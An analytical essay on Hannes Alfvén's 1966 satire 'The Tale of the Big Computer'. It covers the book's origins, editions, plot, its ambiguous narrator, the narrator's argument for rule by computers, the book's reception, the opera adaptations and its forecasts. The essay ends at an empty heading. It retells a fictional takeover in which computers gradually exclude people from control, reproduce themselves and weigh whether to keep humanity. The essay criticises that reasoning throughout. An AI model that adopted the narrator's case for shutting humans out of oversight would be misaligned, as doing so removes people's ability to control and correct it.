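# The Tale of the Big Computer: Hannes Alfvén's 1966 satire on computers succeeding humanity

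## The author, the pseudonym and the story

*The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a short satirical novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who published it under the name Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history book by an unnamed historian in the far future, who describes how computers arose, came to run society and outgrew their need for people. At the end, the most powerful computers are calculating whether to keep any people at all. The narrator thinks all this is splendid. Alfvén did not necessarily agree, so anyone who cites the book needs to distinguish his views from the narrator's.

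### Alfvén and the children's story

Alfvén (1908–1995) studied plasmas, the electrically charged gases that make up the stars. He earned his doctorate at Uppsala in 1934 and spent most of his career at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. According to the Nobel Prize website's biography, *Hannes Alfvén*, he held chairs there in the theory of electricity, in electronics and, from 1963, in plasma physics. In 1970 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on magnetohydrodynamics, the study of how electrically conducting fluids behave in magnetic fields. He also campaigned for disarmament and criticised Sweden's energy policy.

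Sources disagree about where Alfvén held his American post. KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén's visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022) says he divided his working time between Stockholm and Berkeley. The Nobel biography, Physics Today's *Hannes Alfvén* (2018) and *Alfven, Hannes, 1908-*, an entry in the archival directory SNAC, place the post at San Diego from 1967, and the SNAC entry says he spent six months of each year there. San Diego is almost certainly right. The date matters more than the campus because it means that Alfvén wrote the book before he had the American job. Some of the book's jokes are very Swedish. The "unity school" and "basic school", which the narrator admires as steps towards a "nullity school" with almost no lessons, were real Swedish school reforms.

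The idea for a story came from Alfvén's daughter Inger, later a well-known novelist. According to Anna Lundh's 2011 essay in Triple Canopy, also titled *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Inger's five-year-old son Gabriel had grown tired of Winnie the Pooh, so she asked her father to write a fairy tale for his grandson, as A. A. Milne had written a book for his son. The first draft failed. Two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society in flat, technical dialogue, and the subject suited adults better than a child of five. Inger told him so and suggested another angle. He then remembered an old German novel, itself a failure, that looked back from the future. He borrowed that device and finished the book in a few summer months. The original request is still reflected in the Swedish title, where *saga* means a fairy tale, and in the narrator's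 last line, which promises that everyone will live happily ever after.

Alfvén had read George Orwell and Aldous Huxley, and he distrusted the way they moved between science and science fiction without telling the reader which was which. A pseudonym kept his own fiction separate from his scientific work. This mattered particularly in 1966, when he also published a book on cosmology and antimatter under his real name. The pseudonym, Olof Johannesson, was easy to see through, since Olof was his middle name and his father's name was Johannes.

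The pseudonym did not conceal Alfvén's identity for long, although accounts differ on how long. Lundh says it lasted a few weeks and repeats a rumour that the publisher leaked the name to create interest. Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues (2024), in *Maktens maskiner* ("The machines of power"), a history of Swedish mainframe computing, write that the disclosure took some time and that the general public had not heard of Alfvén before the Nobel Prize. The timing of events favours Lundh's account, because the composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl read the book in hospital around the time it came out and wrote to Alfvén soon after going home to propose an opera. By September 1967 the two men were holding a press conference about it. The two accounts may both be right about Alfvén's fame, if his scientific and political circles knew him in 1966 and the wider public did not. His most influential campaign,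 against nuclear power, came some years after the prize, so it is risky to read the book as the work of an established critic of technology.

### Editions

Bonniers of Stockholm published the original, *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*, in the late autumn of 1966. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Johannesson, Olof*, Naomi Walford's English translation came out in 1968 under two titles. Victor Gollancz in London published it as *The Great Computer: A Vision*, and Coward-McCann in New York published it as *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision*. In 1969 Award Books reissued it as a paperback called *The End of Man?* The blurb advertised a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the Big Computer, which the book does not contain; the review blog Schlock Value reproduces the blurb in *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013). The narrator spends one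 paragraph on the possibility of a revolt and dismisses it as foolish and, at worst, local.

A German translation followed in 1970. In Sweden, a paperback came out in 1969, another edition in the 1980s and an illustrated one in 2016. KTH dates the 1980s edition to 1986 and says that it carried Alfvén's own name, while a KTH historian, writing on the funding site Manifund (2024), dates it to 1987. No new English edition has appeared since the Award paperback, though the same historian reported in November 2024 that Stanford University Press was interested in a new edition.

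### Computers in Sweden in 1966

A computer of the time filled a room, and only the armed forces, state agencies and large firms could afford one. Operators fed it punched cards or strips of perforated paper. According to Kaijser and colleagues, 30 per cent of Swedish computers still used paper tape at the start of 1965, and memories ranged from about 4,000 to 40,000 characters, or roughly two to twenty typed pages. Staff therefore collected work into batches, and results often took days. Computers exchanged little data directly, so people usually sent the cards or tapes by post, or drove them over in urgent cases. As late as 1970, Sweden had only 640 modems and no data terminals. Swedish readers had nothing close to the terminals in Alfvén's story, through which people work, shop and vote from home.

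The usual Swedish word for computer was *datamaskin*, "data machine", and Walford's translation alternates between "data machine" and "computer". In 1968 Professor Börje Langefors proposed shortening *datamaskin* to *dator*. A leading newspaper adopted the new word a year later, and Alfvén's title soon sounded old-fashioned.

These machines needed many workers. Edy Velander, head of the Swedish academy of engineering, had predicted in 1955 that many specialists would have to work behind the scenes on planning, coding and maintenance. About 5,500 people worked in Swedish data processing in 1964 and 16,000 ten years later, in addition to some 10,000 women who punched the cards. Alfvén takes this trend to its limit in his story, where retrained workers and clerks become programmers, maintenance staff and administrators until hardly any other occupation is left, and then the whole system collapses.

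Public debate about computers had barely begun when Alfvén's book appeared in 1966. In 1949, Velander had argued in *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines") that a machine might combine the facts at its disposal in complicated ways but could never think creatively. Political debate came later. In December 1967, Kurt Hugosson, a Social Democratic member of parliament, raised the first parliamentary question about computers and privacy, after a company had copied a housing agency's records into a computer and offered them for sale. A census in 1970 caused an uproar in the press, and in 1973 Sweden became the first country with a data protection law. Kaijser and colleagues call the novel Sweden's first critical book about computers, though in ironic form.

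### Older stories of evolving machines

The idea that machines might evolve and displace their makers was by then a century old. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to Samuel Butler, an English writer who read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while working in New Zealand. In 1863 Butler suggested in a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors, and would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. By *Erewhon* (1872) he was gloomier and wrote of machines as parasites on humanity. Alfvén's narrator uses both comparisons but reverses the second, so that people have become parasites on the machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a pampered society perishes when its machinery fails. The American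 writer John W. Campbell came close to Alfvén's prosperous future in "The Machine" (1935), in which the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to make better versions of itself. The machine eventually meets all their basic needs, and they lose their intelligence and the ability to look after themselves. It concludes that its presence harms them and leaves, whereas Alfvén's computers stay and consider whether to get rid of the people. Alfvén's main contribution to the tradition is a takeover that happens through bookkeeping, purchasing, schools, courts and parliamentary procedure.

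### The plot

The first part covers the world before computers. The narrator treats life as a detour, needed because geology could not produce computers directly, and values humans chiefly for having built them. But the narrator also cites a proof, the Sociological Complexity Theorem, that human brains, alone or together, lack the capacity to organise a changing society.

In the second part, computers take over factories, management, schools, courts, hospitals and government. Every home has a teletotal, a terminal for work, shopping and voting. Everyone must wear a minitotal, a wrist version that also reports the wearer's position, and some people accept a neurototal, an implant in the nerves. Then the worldwide network fails. In this Great Disaster, most of humanity dies within a year, largely of hunger and cold. The story's historians still argue about the cause; one theory is that rival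 groups of bureaucrats caused the failure by fighting for control of the central computers.

The third part describes the rebuilding. Survivors equip themselves from museums, restart the computers and decide to keep people away from every vital function. Computers learn to maintain themselves, and about a hundred linked computers form a supercomputer, which can build others without human help. This ends what the narrator calls the symbiotic age, when people and computers depended on each other. Supercomputers are now studying how many humans to keep, if any, and how quickly to reduce their numbers. The narrator awaits the result with complete confidence.

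### Who is the narrator?

The narrator, a historian, never says what kind of being it is. Lundh finds it obvious from the closing pages that the narrator is a computer, and Kaijser and colleagues and the historian writing on Manifund also read the book that way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction allows that the narrator may be human.

In the last chapters, the narrator does sound like a computer. The narrator calls humans "they", says they lead a pleasant life and press buttons, and asks what they do in return. "Our culture" could flourish even if man disappeared. The strongest sign is that the narrator wonders whether "our society can afford mankind", which a human would be unlikely to ask.

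Earlier passages suggest instead that the narrator is human. The narrator writes that "all of us when touring" will have seen the ruined cities and tried to imagine living in their little cells. Tourists elsewhere in the book are people, and they panic when a re-enactment of city traffic fills the street with exhaust. The narrator is also an outsider to the great decision, unsure how computers view "the human problem" and able only to hope that they will show at least the consideration people once showed to horses. This last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary computer might know as little as any person about what the supercomputers are working out.

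Alfvén seems to have made the narrator's identity a puzzle on purpose. In a chapter on brain-like circuits, the narrator mentions that it had become difficult to tell whether a person or a computer had written, for example, a historical thesis. The book is itself presented as a historical thesis, so the remark implies that its style is a poor guide to who or what wrote it. One Swedish critic made a similar joke before Alfvén was revealed as the author, suggesting that so logical a writer must have come out of a computer laboratory.

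The best evidence that the narrator is a computer lies outside the novel. Alfvén and Inger drafted a libretto for Blomdahl's opera, which was unfinished when Blomdahl died in 1968. One column of the draft is headed "Olof Johannesson", and a synthetic voice, "unreal" and "unengaged", was to deliver that part. So Alfvén was willing to have a machine tell the story, at least on stage. The Encyclopedia's hedge fits the book better, because the narrator's "we" changes with the subject. It includes the tourists when the target is big cities, but leaves people out when the subject is what they cost to feed. The text allows for a human narrator, and one who had learned to think of humanity as an expense would arguably make the satire harsher.

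## The narrator's case for rule by computers

The narrator starts from human welfare. People want a society that avoids war and keeps improving, but running one takes more thinking than human brains can manage. Computers can do it, so people sensibly hand them one job after another. Those who keep control of the computers then bring about a catastrophe, and the survivors shut people out of everything important. By the end the computers no longer need people, and the narrator asks whether people are worth the resources they use.

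Several steps in this argument fail, and Alfvén seems to have intended some of these failures. The narrator often supplies the fact that exposes a gap, and in those cases the gap is probably deliberate. Lundh quotes the jacket of the British edition, which describes the book as a "witty and sardonic comment upon our world". But Lundh also finds Alfvén's own suspicion of politicians and bureaucrats in the book, so Alfvén may have shared some of the narrator's complaints about human government.

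### Evolution as a detour

In "The Origin of Life", an early chapter of Walford's 1968 translation, the narrator credits "our poets" with the idea that nature first tried to make computers directly out of rock and turned to living things only when that failed. Within a paragraph, the narrator states this as fact. In the next chapter, the amoeba seems pointless to the narrator until nerves appear and begin to look like wiring. Mammals, in this account, outlast the dinosaurs because their nervous systems are quicker and so more like computers, and the ape-man becomes human when he learns to do mathematics.

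This is teleology, the explanation of events by a purpose they serve. The narrator admits in "The Origin of Man" that a strict historian should avoid it, but uses it anyway. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction sums up the book as an argument that humanity is merely a stage in the evolution of machines, and another of its entries traces the idea back to Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932). The summary fits the narrator's view, but Alfvén seems to be parodying the way people tell the same story about themselves. Late in the book the narrator mocks man for calling himself "the lord of creation" because of his superior intelligence, although the narrator's own case for computers also rests on superior intelligence.

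The narrator could drop the talk of purpose and rest the case on what computers can do. That reply works until the final chapter.

### The Sociological Complexity Theorem

According to "Pre-Computer Man", a good society must be stable enough to avoid war and progressive enough to keep raising living standards, since people who see no improvement revolt. Social planners have trouble achieving this because their work takes too long. Meteorologists had the same problem before computers, when they could calculate the weather three days ahead but needed more than three days to do it. The leaders of a society that never changes have time to study it and gradually work out a good arrangement, but when technology is advancing, new inventions arrive while they are still studying the old situation, and their measures may do the opposite of what they intended. "The New Constitution" estimates that a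 government takes about five years to notice a change and another five to act.

The narrator grants that enough brains working together could in theory think fast enough. But speech and writing are slow, and organisations become less effective as they grow. A simple formula, which is not in the book, captures the reasoning. Suppose a study takes one person W hours, n people share it equally, and each adds c hours of coordination. The total time is W/n + cn. It falls at first as people join, then rises, and never drops below 2√(Wc). In these terms, the theorem is that society changes in less time than even this minimum.

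In this form, the theorem depends on how difficult communication is, and the inventions in the narrator's own account keep making it easier. The neurototal, a nerve implant, connects human brains with one another far more efficiently than speech does, so the proof might not apply to people who had one. The narrator could answer that the implant had not become universal before the Great Disaster and works only through the computer network anyway. This is a fair answer, but it is a better argument for people and computers working together than for computers ruling alone.

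The narrator never gives the proof, but calls it mathematically cogent, ranks it among the finest achievements of its age, and says that the details lie beyond the scope of the study. Alfvén worked in mathematical physics and must have known how it would look to omit a proof on which the whole case depends. The narrator can defend the theorem by pointing to the wars, arms races and unlivable cities of the time before computers. Repeated failure is evidence that a task is difficult, but it does not prove that the task is impossible. The narrator compares the problem to flight, claiming that nobody could fly before the internal combustion engine because human muscles were too weak, but balloons carried people in 1783.

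The weather comparison is also weak because a forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas computers that plan a society also speed up the inventions that make plans obsolete. Even a sound proof that people cannot organise a changing society without computers would not show that computers can organise one, and the first society they ran collapsed.

### Handing over control

Computers gain most of their authority through small conveniences. "Automation by the Computer" describes a managing director who used to choose between plans largely by guessing. A computer now works out the profit or loss from each plan, and the director picks the highest figure. He has to trust the figures because the calculation is too complex for him to check. When he goes on holiday, he lets the computer choose the plan as well. It goes on to read the technical literature, compare machinery catalogues, watch prices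 and do the buying. A salesman's charm has no effect on a computer, so the director's suppliers must use computers to sell to him. Finally, the computers also draw up the plans, which leaves the director with business trips and entertaining.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), expected people to set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results while machines did the routine work. Alfvén's narrator also uses the word "symbiosis", but for an arrangement in which people lose their tasks one at a time. The director's goal remains profit, but the computer takes over choosing the criteria and judging the results.

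Ministers put up more resistance, and in "The New Constitution" they oppose the idea of a machine replacing them. Technicians then propose a new computer to reorganise the administration. The ministers have been too busy staying in office to follow technical developments, so they cannot tell from the wiring diagram that the machine will replace them, and they approve it. The narrator says the technicians never had the chance to explain the details. By the time the ministers understand, they can do nothing, because none of them knows how to program. The machine that replaces them stands in a gilt frame under a gilt crown, inscribed "H. M. Government Machine". Members of the government may sign each mile of tape it produces and tour the country praising its wisdom. Later this machine also loses its functions to other computers, and only its tape punch still works.

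The historian writing on Manifund emphasises that people willingly hand over control once they see what computers can do. That fits the director but not the ministers, who had refused the change and got it anyway through a document they could not read. The narrator would presumably reply that ministers who cannot read such a document should not govern.

Parliament grows until every citizen is a member. All may speak, on parallel channels, and the teletotal rings when it is time to vote. Many people cannot follow the proposals, so a new rule puts the one the computers judge best at the top of the list. An attachment called the automatic voter then votes yes to Proposal No. 1 and no to the rest without disturbing its owner. The narrator defends this by arguing that anyone may switch the device off without penalty, whereas members of the old parliaments seldom dared to vote against their party.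 The Schlock Value reviewer laughed at this passage and read it as satire on party-line voting, with the machine speeding up voting that was already thoughtless.

The narrator does not mention that computers control the list, since they write the proposals and rank them. An automatic yes also does not show what people want. The courts in "The New Jurisprudence" offer a similar freedom, in that a convicted person can have a sentence quashed by finding one error in the mile-long tapes that record the computer's operations. Alfvén surely intended the joke in both cases, since the narrator carefully lists rights that hardly anyone can use.

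### The Great Disaster and its explanations

The worldwide network fails almost everywhere at once. In "Society Ceases to Function", the teletotal goes silent, comes back with reports of faults, and then goes silent for good. People who order food still get an acknowledgement, but the food never arrives. Within about two days they are hungry, and they cannot restart the system because its parts depend on one another. They get some power stations going, but the factories soon stop for lack of raw materials, and then the power stations stop for lack of spare parts.

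The chaos destroyed most of the evidence. Historians in the story agree that the network was highly centralised and that such systems tend to become unstable, but they disagree about what set off the collapse. "Causes of Catastrophe" gives four explanations. The narrator does not go through the remedies in the last column below, but they follow naturally from the explanations.

| Explanation | How the network fails | What might prevent a repeat |
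|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted power cut | A central computer sends a faulty signal that cuts off its own electricity, so it cannot send a correction | Independent power supplies |
| Computers diverted by mistake | Central computers facing an emergency take over the machines that run the power supply | Reserving those machines for the power supply |
| Fight among administrators | Rival groups sabotage one another's computers to win control of the central ones | Stopping any group from controlling the centre |
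| Parkinson's Law | Offices grow regardless of their work until everyone is a bureaucrat and the system breaks down | Limits on bureaucracy |

The narrator gives the most space to the fight among administrators. They have already abolished the jobs of workers, clerks, teachers and managers, and only one another's jobs are left. They resemble a shipwrecked crew that has run out of food, each man knowing that somebody must begin the cannibalism. Their battle of signals may have lasted less than a second. The narrator treats Parkinson's Law, which began as a joke by the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson, as an established finding that only administrators and professional sociologists refused to accept.

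Two of the four explanations blame people directly, and nobody in the story has proved either. Over the following chapters, the narrator begins to treat human guilt as fact without offering any new evidence. In "The New Culture", the bureaucratic theory is still unproved but keeps people on their guard. One chapter later, the narrator calls too much faith in human abilities one of the main causes of the collapse. By "A New Age Begins", the narrator says that the human lust for power was "after all" responsible.

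The shift is so orderly that Alfvén probably planned it, and he supplies a motive for it. In "The Big City", the narrator notices that historians increasingly attribute the old cities to human stupidity, and connects this with a "general tendency to disparage human achievement" as the revolutionary event approaches. Readers can make the same slip, as when The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction states without qualification that human intervention causes the disaster.

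### Removing people

The narrator's best defence is that the survivors could not rule out sabotage and did not need to be certain of it before removing the opportunity for it. Panicking people had also neglected and smashed computers after the failure, and bureaucrats had apparently blocked an earlier plan for automatic maintenance because it threatened their positions.

But the panic came after the power had failed, and a self-repairing network cannot repair anything without electricity. The failed network already ran almost everything, and the remedy gives the new one even more to run. The only space colony to survive was the Mars base, whose builders had made it as independent as possible because supplies from Earth were hard to deliver. The story supports local independence at least as strongly as it supports excluding people, but the narrator never draws that conclusion.

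Computers take over their own maintenance and production in stages. First, each computer gets a maintenance unit that finds faults and orders spare parts from computer-run factories. Then people realize that engineers still help make new computers and might go on strike, so they build special computers to produce the ordinary ones. People still have to make the special computers until there is a supercomputer that can produce more of its own kind. Computers also mine the raw materials, so the process no longer needs anyone. The narrator compares this to the origin of life. At every stage, people count as a danger because something still depends on them, so by this reasoning they have to be excluded until nothing depends on them.

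The narrator also changes the grounds for the argument. According to the theorem, brains think too slowly, and computers can make up the difference. In "Computer-Controlled Computer Maintenance", the narrator instead argues that boosting people's intellects is useless because their moral sense failed. Without the Great Disaster, the theorem would justify only a partnership between people and computers.

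The survivors' recovery is a problem for the narrator's argument. In "The Rebirth of Culture", with no help from computers, they learn from old tools, repair bicycles, sail between settlements, found schools and eventually restart the computers, which had stood useless without current. The narrator could reply that there was far less to organise, because the population was small and people were reconstructing things that had existed before. That is reasonable, but the narrator would then have to accept that people can run a changing society if it is simple enough.

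### Cleverer than the brain, and without ambition

The narrator ranks brains and machines by a "coefficient of combination". It covers how many combinations of signals a brain or machine can form, how well it matches them with its memory, and how readily it acts on them or starts something of its own. The first computers scored below a dog. A single modern computer scores above the dog but below a person, and a supercomputer scores above the person. As with the theorem, the narrator omits the exact definition, calling it "somewhat complicated".

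"PSC Circuits" describes Alfvén's fictional psychocyclic circuits, loops in the human brain that play a large part in judgement, meaning and initiative. Engineers copy them into computers. Machines with many of these circuits produce the most "profound" art, but they also break off calculations and begin others that nobody requested. The narrator therefore holds that a computer running important organisational matters should have none. By this account, the machines best suited to governing lack the circuits most closely linked with judgement. The narrator passes over this, but it is hard to believe that Alfvén did. A defender could say that an administrator needs reliability more than originality. That is plausible for stock control, but less so for deciding the future of humanity.

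In "Computers and Men", the narrator claims that computers are morally superior to humans. Human brains evolved as weapons, so cunning and self-advancement came first, and most people who gained power used it to get more. Computers began as problem-solvers and never needed or wanted power, because they could always count on the only things they required, electricity and maintenance.

Two details weaken this argument. The narrator admits that nobody is sure which brain circuits produce the lust for power, so engineers may have copied them without knowing it. The Great Disaster also cut off the computers' electricity for years, so their supply was not always secure. Since then they have gained control of mines, factories, transport and their own reproduction. The narrator could fairly answer that people gave them this control and they never fought for it. But people's safety then depends on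 the computers' goals, which could be harmful even if the computers have no lust for power.

### Whether to keep people

In the last chapter, "A New Age Begins", many supercomputers spend most of their time working out what to do about people. The historian writing on Manifund says the book's danger comes from collapsing bureaucracy, not hostile machines. That describes the Great Disaster well. The machines in the last chapter aren't hostile either, but the danger there arises in a society that is working perfectly.

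The narrator first takes comfort from tradition. When engines replaced horses, people kept a fraction of the horses rather than wiping them out, and the narrator reasons that computers should show humans at least as much consideration. This is bleak comfort, since so few horses remained. Tradition also offers little protection elsewhere in the book. People preserved the Government Machine for tradition's sake but later left it out in the rain.

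Insurance is a better reason, since people rebuilt the computers once and might have to do so again. But this reason weakens as the system becomes more reliable, and the narrator suspects that the risk may already be negligible. People would also need the right skills. After the Great Disaster, those who had gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby had the best chance of surviving, whereas the people of the narrator's time live in luxury and press buttons.

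The narrator then considers whether people threaten the system's security, and decides that they are too slow, too grateful and too dependent on computer-run production to revolt effectively. This removes one reason for getting rid of them, but it also means they cannot influence the decision.

The last consideration is cost, which the narrator expects to matter a great deal. Society is richer than ever before, but the narrator says wealth is no excuse for waste and doubts whether society can afford people at all. Alfvén is plainly making fun of the language of public economy. He also lets the narrator change standards. The narrator first argued that computers deserved to rule because they would give people peace and comfort, but now treats that comfort as an expense and never explains who would benefit from the savings.

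The only reply left is the opening chapters' claim that evolution was always aiming at computers and people were the means of producing them. If so, it makes sense to ask what people do in return for being supported. But the narrator has already conceded, in "The Origin of Man", that this view is mystical and biased.

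## How readers have judged the book and its forecasts

Readers have taken the book as a satire, as a warning and, more recently, as a prophecy. Lundh describes it as an instant success in Sweden. Judith Merril reviewed the English translation in the June 1968 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, according to the bibliographic site Author Wars. Harvey Gardner reviewed it for the New York Times without knowing who Olof Johannesson was. Werner Wiskari, who had reported on the planned opera for the same paper, wrote in to correct him.

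Scholars have paid the book less attention. Science fiction was on the fringes of Swedish literature, and *Häpna!*, one of the magazines Jerry Määttä covers in his thesis *Raketsommar* (2006), closed the year Alfvén's book came out. Jakob Lien's thesis *Maskintankar* is about people and digital technology in Swedish literature from 1965 to 1980. In a 2024 review of it, Christian Mehrstam points out that Lien passed over Alfvén's book even though it was an obvious choice.

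### Satire, warning or neither

Lundh quotes a critic who found the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation", and much of the humour depends on this flatness. In "The Big City", for example, future historians solemnly discuss why people built large cities. According to the ignorance theory, the planners were stupid, since their measures made the traffic, noise and air worse. Opponents reply that the planners' speeches show great wisdom and foresight. The termite theory is that people copied termite heaps, with exhaust fumes in place of the scents that regulate a colony. The pyramid theory is that people had an unconscious urge to pile up stone. Stockholm was tearing down much of its old centre at the time to make room for offices and traffic, so Swedish readers would have recognised the planners.

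Schlock Value reads the satire as mainly about people, who use computers to do what they were already doing, but faster and with less effort. The automatic voter fits this reading, the last chapter less well, because by then people do hardly anything and the computers make the decisions.

The same reviewer thought the religious jokes didn't work and never came up again after the first computer's arrival, but Alfvén does return to them. The first computer appears in what may have been a converted stable, with lights that flash like stars, and the calendar starts from that moment, with B.C. meaning "Before Computer" and A.D. meaning "After Data". Later, computers "replenish the earth", and nobody in the narrator's time uses the word "manufacture" for them. The jokes also show that the narrator, supposedly a sober historian, treats the subject with reverence.

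Others have used the book as a warning. In 1973 the German computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein (1937–2015) used it to start a public debate about the future role of computers. Brunnstein strongly influenced German law on computer security and privacy, but there is little basis for crediting the book with that. How far it influenced anyone's policy is unclear, and the state of Hesse had already passed a data protection law in 1970.

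The publisher's summary of the Hungarian edition, *A nagy számítógép*, on Goodreads is a much blunter warning. According to the summary, the perfect civilisation destroys itself by eliminating its own purpose, human beings, though the narrator would disagree that they are its purpose.

Lundh finds no clear position for or against technology in the book, and calls it neither utopian nor dystopian, or else both. Her reading seems right about the machines, which give people comfort but also leave them helpless. It is less convincing about politicians and administrators, whom Alfvén mocks throughout.

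The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the book "a chilling perspective on our ultimate purpose". The narrator does not always take the talk of purpose so seriously. The final chapter is chilling even for a reader who thinks humanity has no purpose, because people's survival there depends on a calculation they can neither see nor influence.

### Two operas and a supposed cult

Blomdahl wanted his opera to "assault" both ears and eyes. He planned to make 50 to 60 per cent of the music from electronic and recorded sounds, including the heartbeats of cardiac patients, himself among them. Cosmic radiation would partly control the tape recorders, so every performance would sound different. There would be no arias, and the narrator's synthetic voice would be the only soloist. Blomdahl told the press that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer". The Royal Opera in Stockholm commissioned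 the work for its 1969–70 season, and its director announced that the Metropolitan Opera in New York had invited the production.

Blomdahl spent about a year preparing and had just telephoned Alfvén to say he was ready to start composing when he died of a heart attack. Biographies of Blomdahl give the date as 14 June 1968, which was a Friday. Lundh gives it as Friday, 14 July 1968, but that was a Sunday.

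More than fifty years later, Åsa and Carl Unander-Scharin wrote a new opera based on the book. KTH had planned it for December 2020, the fiftieth anniversary of Alfvén's Nobel Prize, but the pandemic delayed it until December 2022. Seventeen performances were planned in the underground hall that had once housed KTH's nuclear reactor, although Alfvén had campaigned against nuclear power. The score called for four singers, five instrumentalists, a dancer and a recorded singer as the voice from the future. The Unander-Scharins also built an instrument that let a performer wearing special rings play an old cinema organ from a distance.

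Carl Unander-Scharin said the opera raises the question of where people could be heading "if we don't think this through", so the new version is also a warning. KTH's *About the opera* instead describes the book's computer as "wise and all-knowing", as the narrator would.

KTH also calls the book a cult classic in Silicon Valley, but the only evidence it gives is a remark by Leif Handberg, who managed the opera project. The Computer History Museum in Mountain View holds a copy of the 1969 paperback. According to the museum's catalogue entry, *The end of man?*, the copy came from the science fiction collection of Abbe Mowshowitz, an academic computer scientist. Mowshowitz also edited the anthology *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction*, which includes part of the book, according to Author Wars' *The Tale of the Big Computer (excerpt)*. The museum's copy therefore mainly shows that one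 scholar was interested in the book.

Lundh found another admirer in Billy Klüver, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, but Klüver worked in New Jersey and had been Alfvén's student. George Dyson named a chapter of *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), his history of early computing, after Alfvén's book, and a commenter on Schlock Value discovered Alfvén's book through Dyson's. The book clearly has some following among people interested in the history of computers, but this falls far short of a cult in Silicon Valley.

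### The record of the forecasts

Recent readers mostly praise the book's foresight. On Goodreads, where 59 people have given it an average rating of about 3.6 out of 5, nearly every written review mentions how much it got right. A reader in 2009 recognised telecommuting and mobile phones, another in 2014 added Amazon's delivery drones, and another in 2024 added smartwatches. A reader in 2018 thought Alfvén had the internet almost exactly right in theory but had imagined a society nothing like the present one.

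It is unclear how much of this Alfvén meant as prediction. Meyer-Spasche (2019), in *Some Remarks on the Impact of Computers on Mathematics and Physics*, writes that he was convinced computers would deeply affect all of society, but cites only the novel. She notes that his 1970 Nobel lecture discussed new scientific instruments without mentioning computers. The Schlock Value reviewer saw a claim on Wikipedia that Alfvén had long distrusted computers, but found no source for it.

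According to Lundh, Alfvén and Blomdahl talked at a press conference in September 1967 about computers relieving people of chores and eventually of thinking. This is probably the best evidence that Alfvén took the general direction of the story seriously, whatever he thought of the details. But the two men were publicising an opera, so it should not be given too much weight.

The forecasts also have almost no dates, so most can never be proven wrong, because they could still come true later. Some are plainly jokes and shouldn't count as failed predictions. In the "health factories" of Walford's translation, patients travel through on a conveyor belt, the dead count as waste products, and an automatic shovel delivers three portions of earth in hygienic plastic. The table below therefore compares the book with the world of December 2026 but doesn't score its forecasts.

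| In the book | What exists in 2026 | What has not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and shopping from home | Both are ordinary | Offices and shops remain |
| Wrist device that monitors health | Smartwatches measure pulse, detect falls and call for help | No country makes everyone wear one |
| Nerve implants | Many deaf people have cochlear implants; a few paralysed people control computers through brain implants | Healthy people do not use implants to communicate |
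| Machine translation | Phones translate speech between major languages | People still study foreign languages |
| Crime prediction | Some police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them | Governments do not routinely test whole populations and lock up likely offenders |
| Abolished schools | Pupils can look up almost anything and take lessons online | Compulsory schooling remains |
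| Emptied cities | Many office workers spend part of the week at home | The world's urban population is still growing |
| End of war | Armies use AI to help find targets | Wars continue |

Alfvén predicted devices much better than he predicted their effects on society. The narrator assumes that an institution disappears once a machine can do its job. People leave the cities because they can meet by teletotal, and they close the schools because they can look things up. But the narrator also gives a good reason to doubt this, remarking in "The Big City" that cities kept growing long after the telephone and television had let people talk to and see one another from a distance. Since cities survived those inventions, there was little reason to expect a better videophone to empty them. People evidently live in cities for reasons that the narrator's historians have missed, which may be part of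 the joke.

The book's devices were less original than later readers tend to assume. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy had worn a two-way wrist radio since 1946 and a wrist television since 1964. Alfvén was more inventive about how people would use such devices. In his remote meetings, a computer places everyone in a standard picture of a boardroom, where a member seems to be listening with interest but is dozing in an armchair at home. In 2020, Microsoft added a feature to its Teams software that shows the participants in a video meeting seated together in a virtual room.

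Readers have mostly overlooked one of the book's closest matches to later events. The wrist device in the book has an attachment that sends the wearer's temperature, pulse and blood pressure to health centres. When someone turns out to be infectious, a computer uses the location records to find everyone who has been nearby. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries tried to trace contacts in much the same way with phone apps, though these often recorded nearby phones instead of the user's location.

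Judgments of Alfvén's forecast about machine translation can depend heavily on when they are made. His narrator describes crude early translations that improve until the machines master "all linguistic subtleties". In 1966, the year the book appeared, an American government committee called ALPAC reported that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. The Goodreads reader of 2014 counted Alfvén's forecast among the predictions that were a little off, because translation was still a hard problem. By 2026, it looks like one of the better ones, although current systems learn from enormous quantities of text rather than looking up words and phrases in a stored dictionary, as Alfvén's machines do.

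In the book's account of crime prediction, the social detail matters more than the technology. In "The New Jurisprudence", a computer tests people's psychology through their wrist devices, and the state interns anyone who seems likely to offend until their test results improve. The narrator insists that this "did not of course commit the suspect in any way". Offences in each category fall, but the number of categories grows so fast that total crime rises.

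The narrator also thinks it fortunate that nobody had invented the wrist device in the age of dictatorships, when a despot could have abused it, but sees no such danger in a perfect democracy. Alfvén clearly wanted readers to see the danger. European lawmakers evidently saw it too. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

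### Who does the mathematics?

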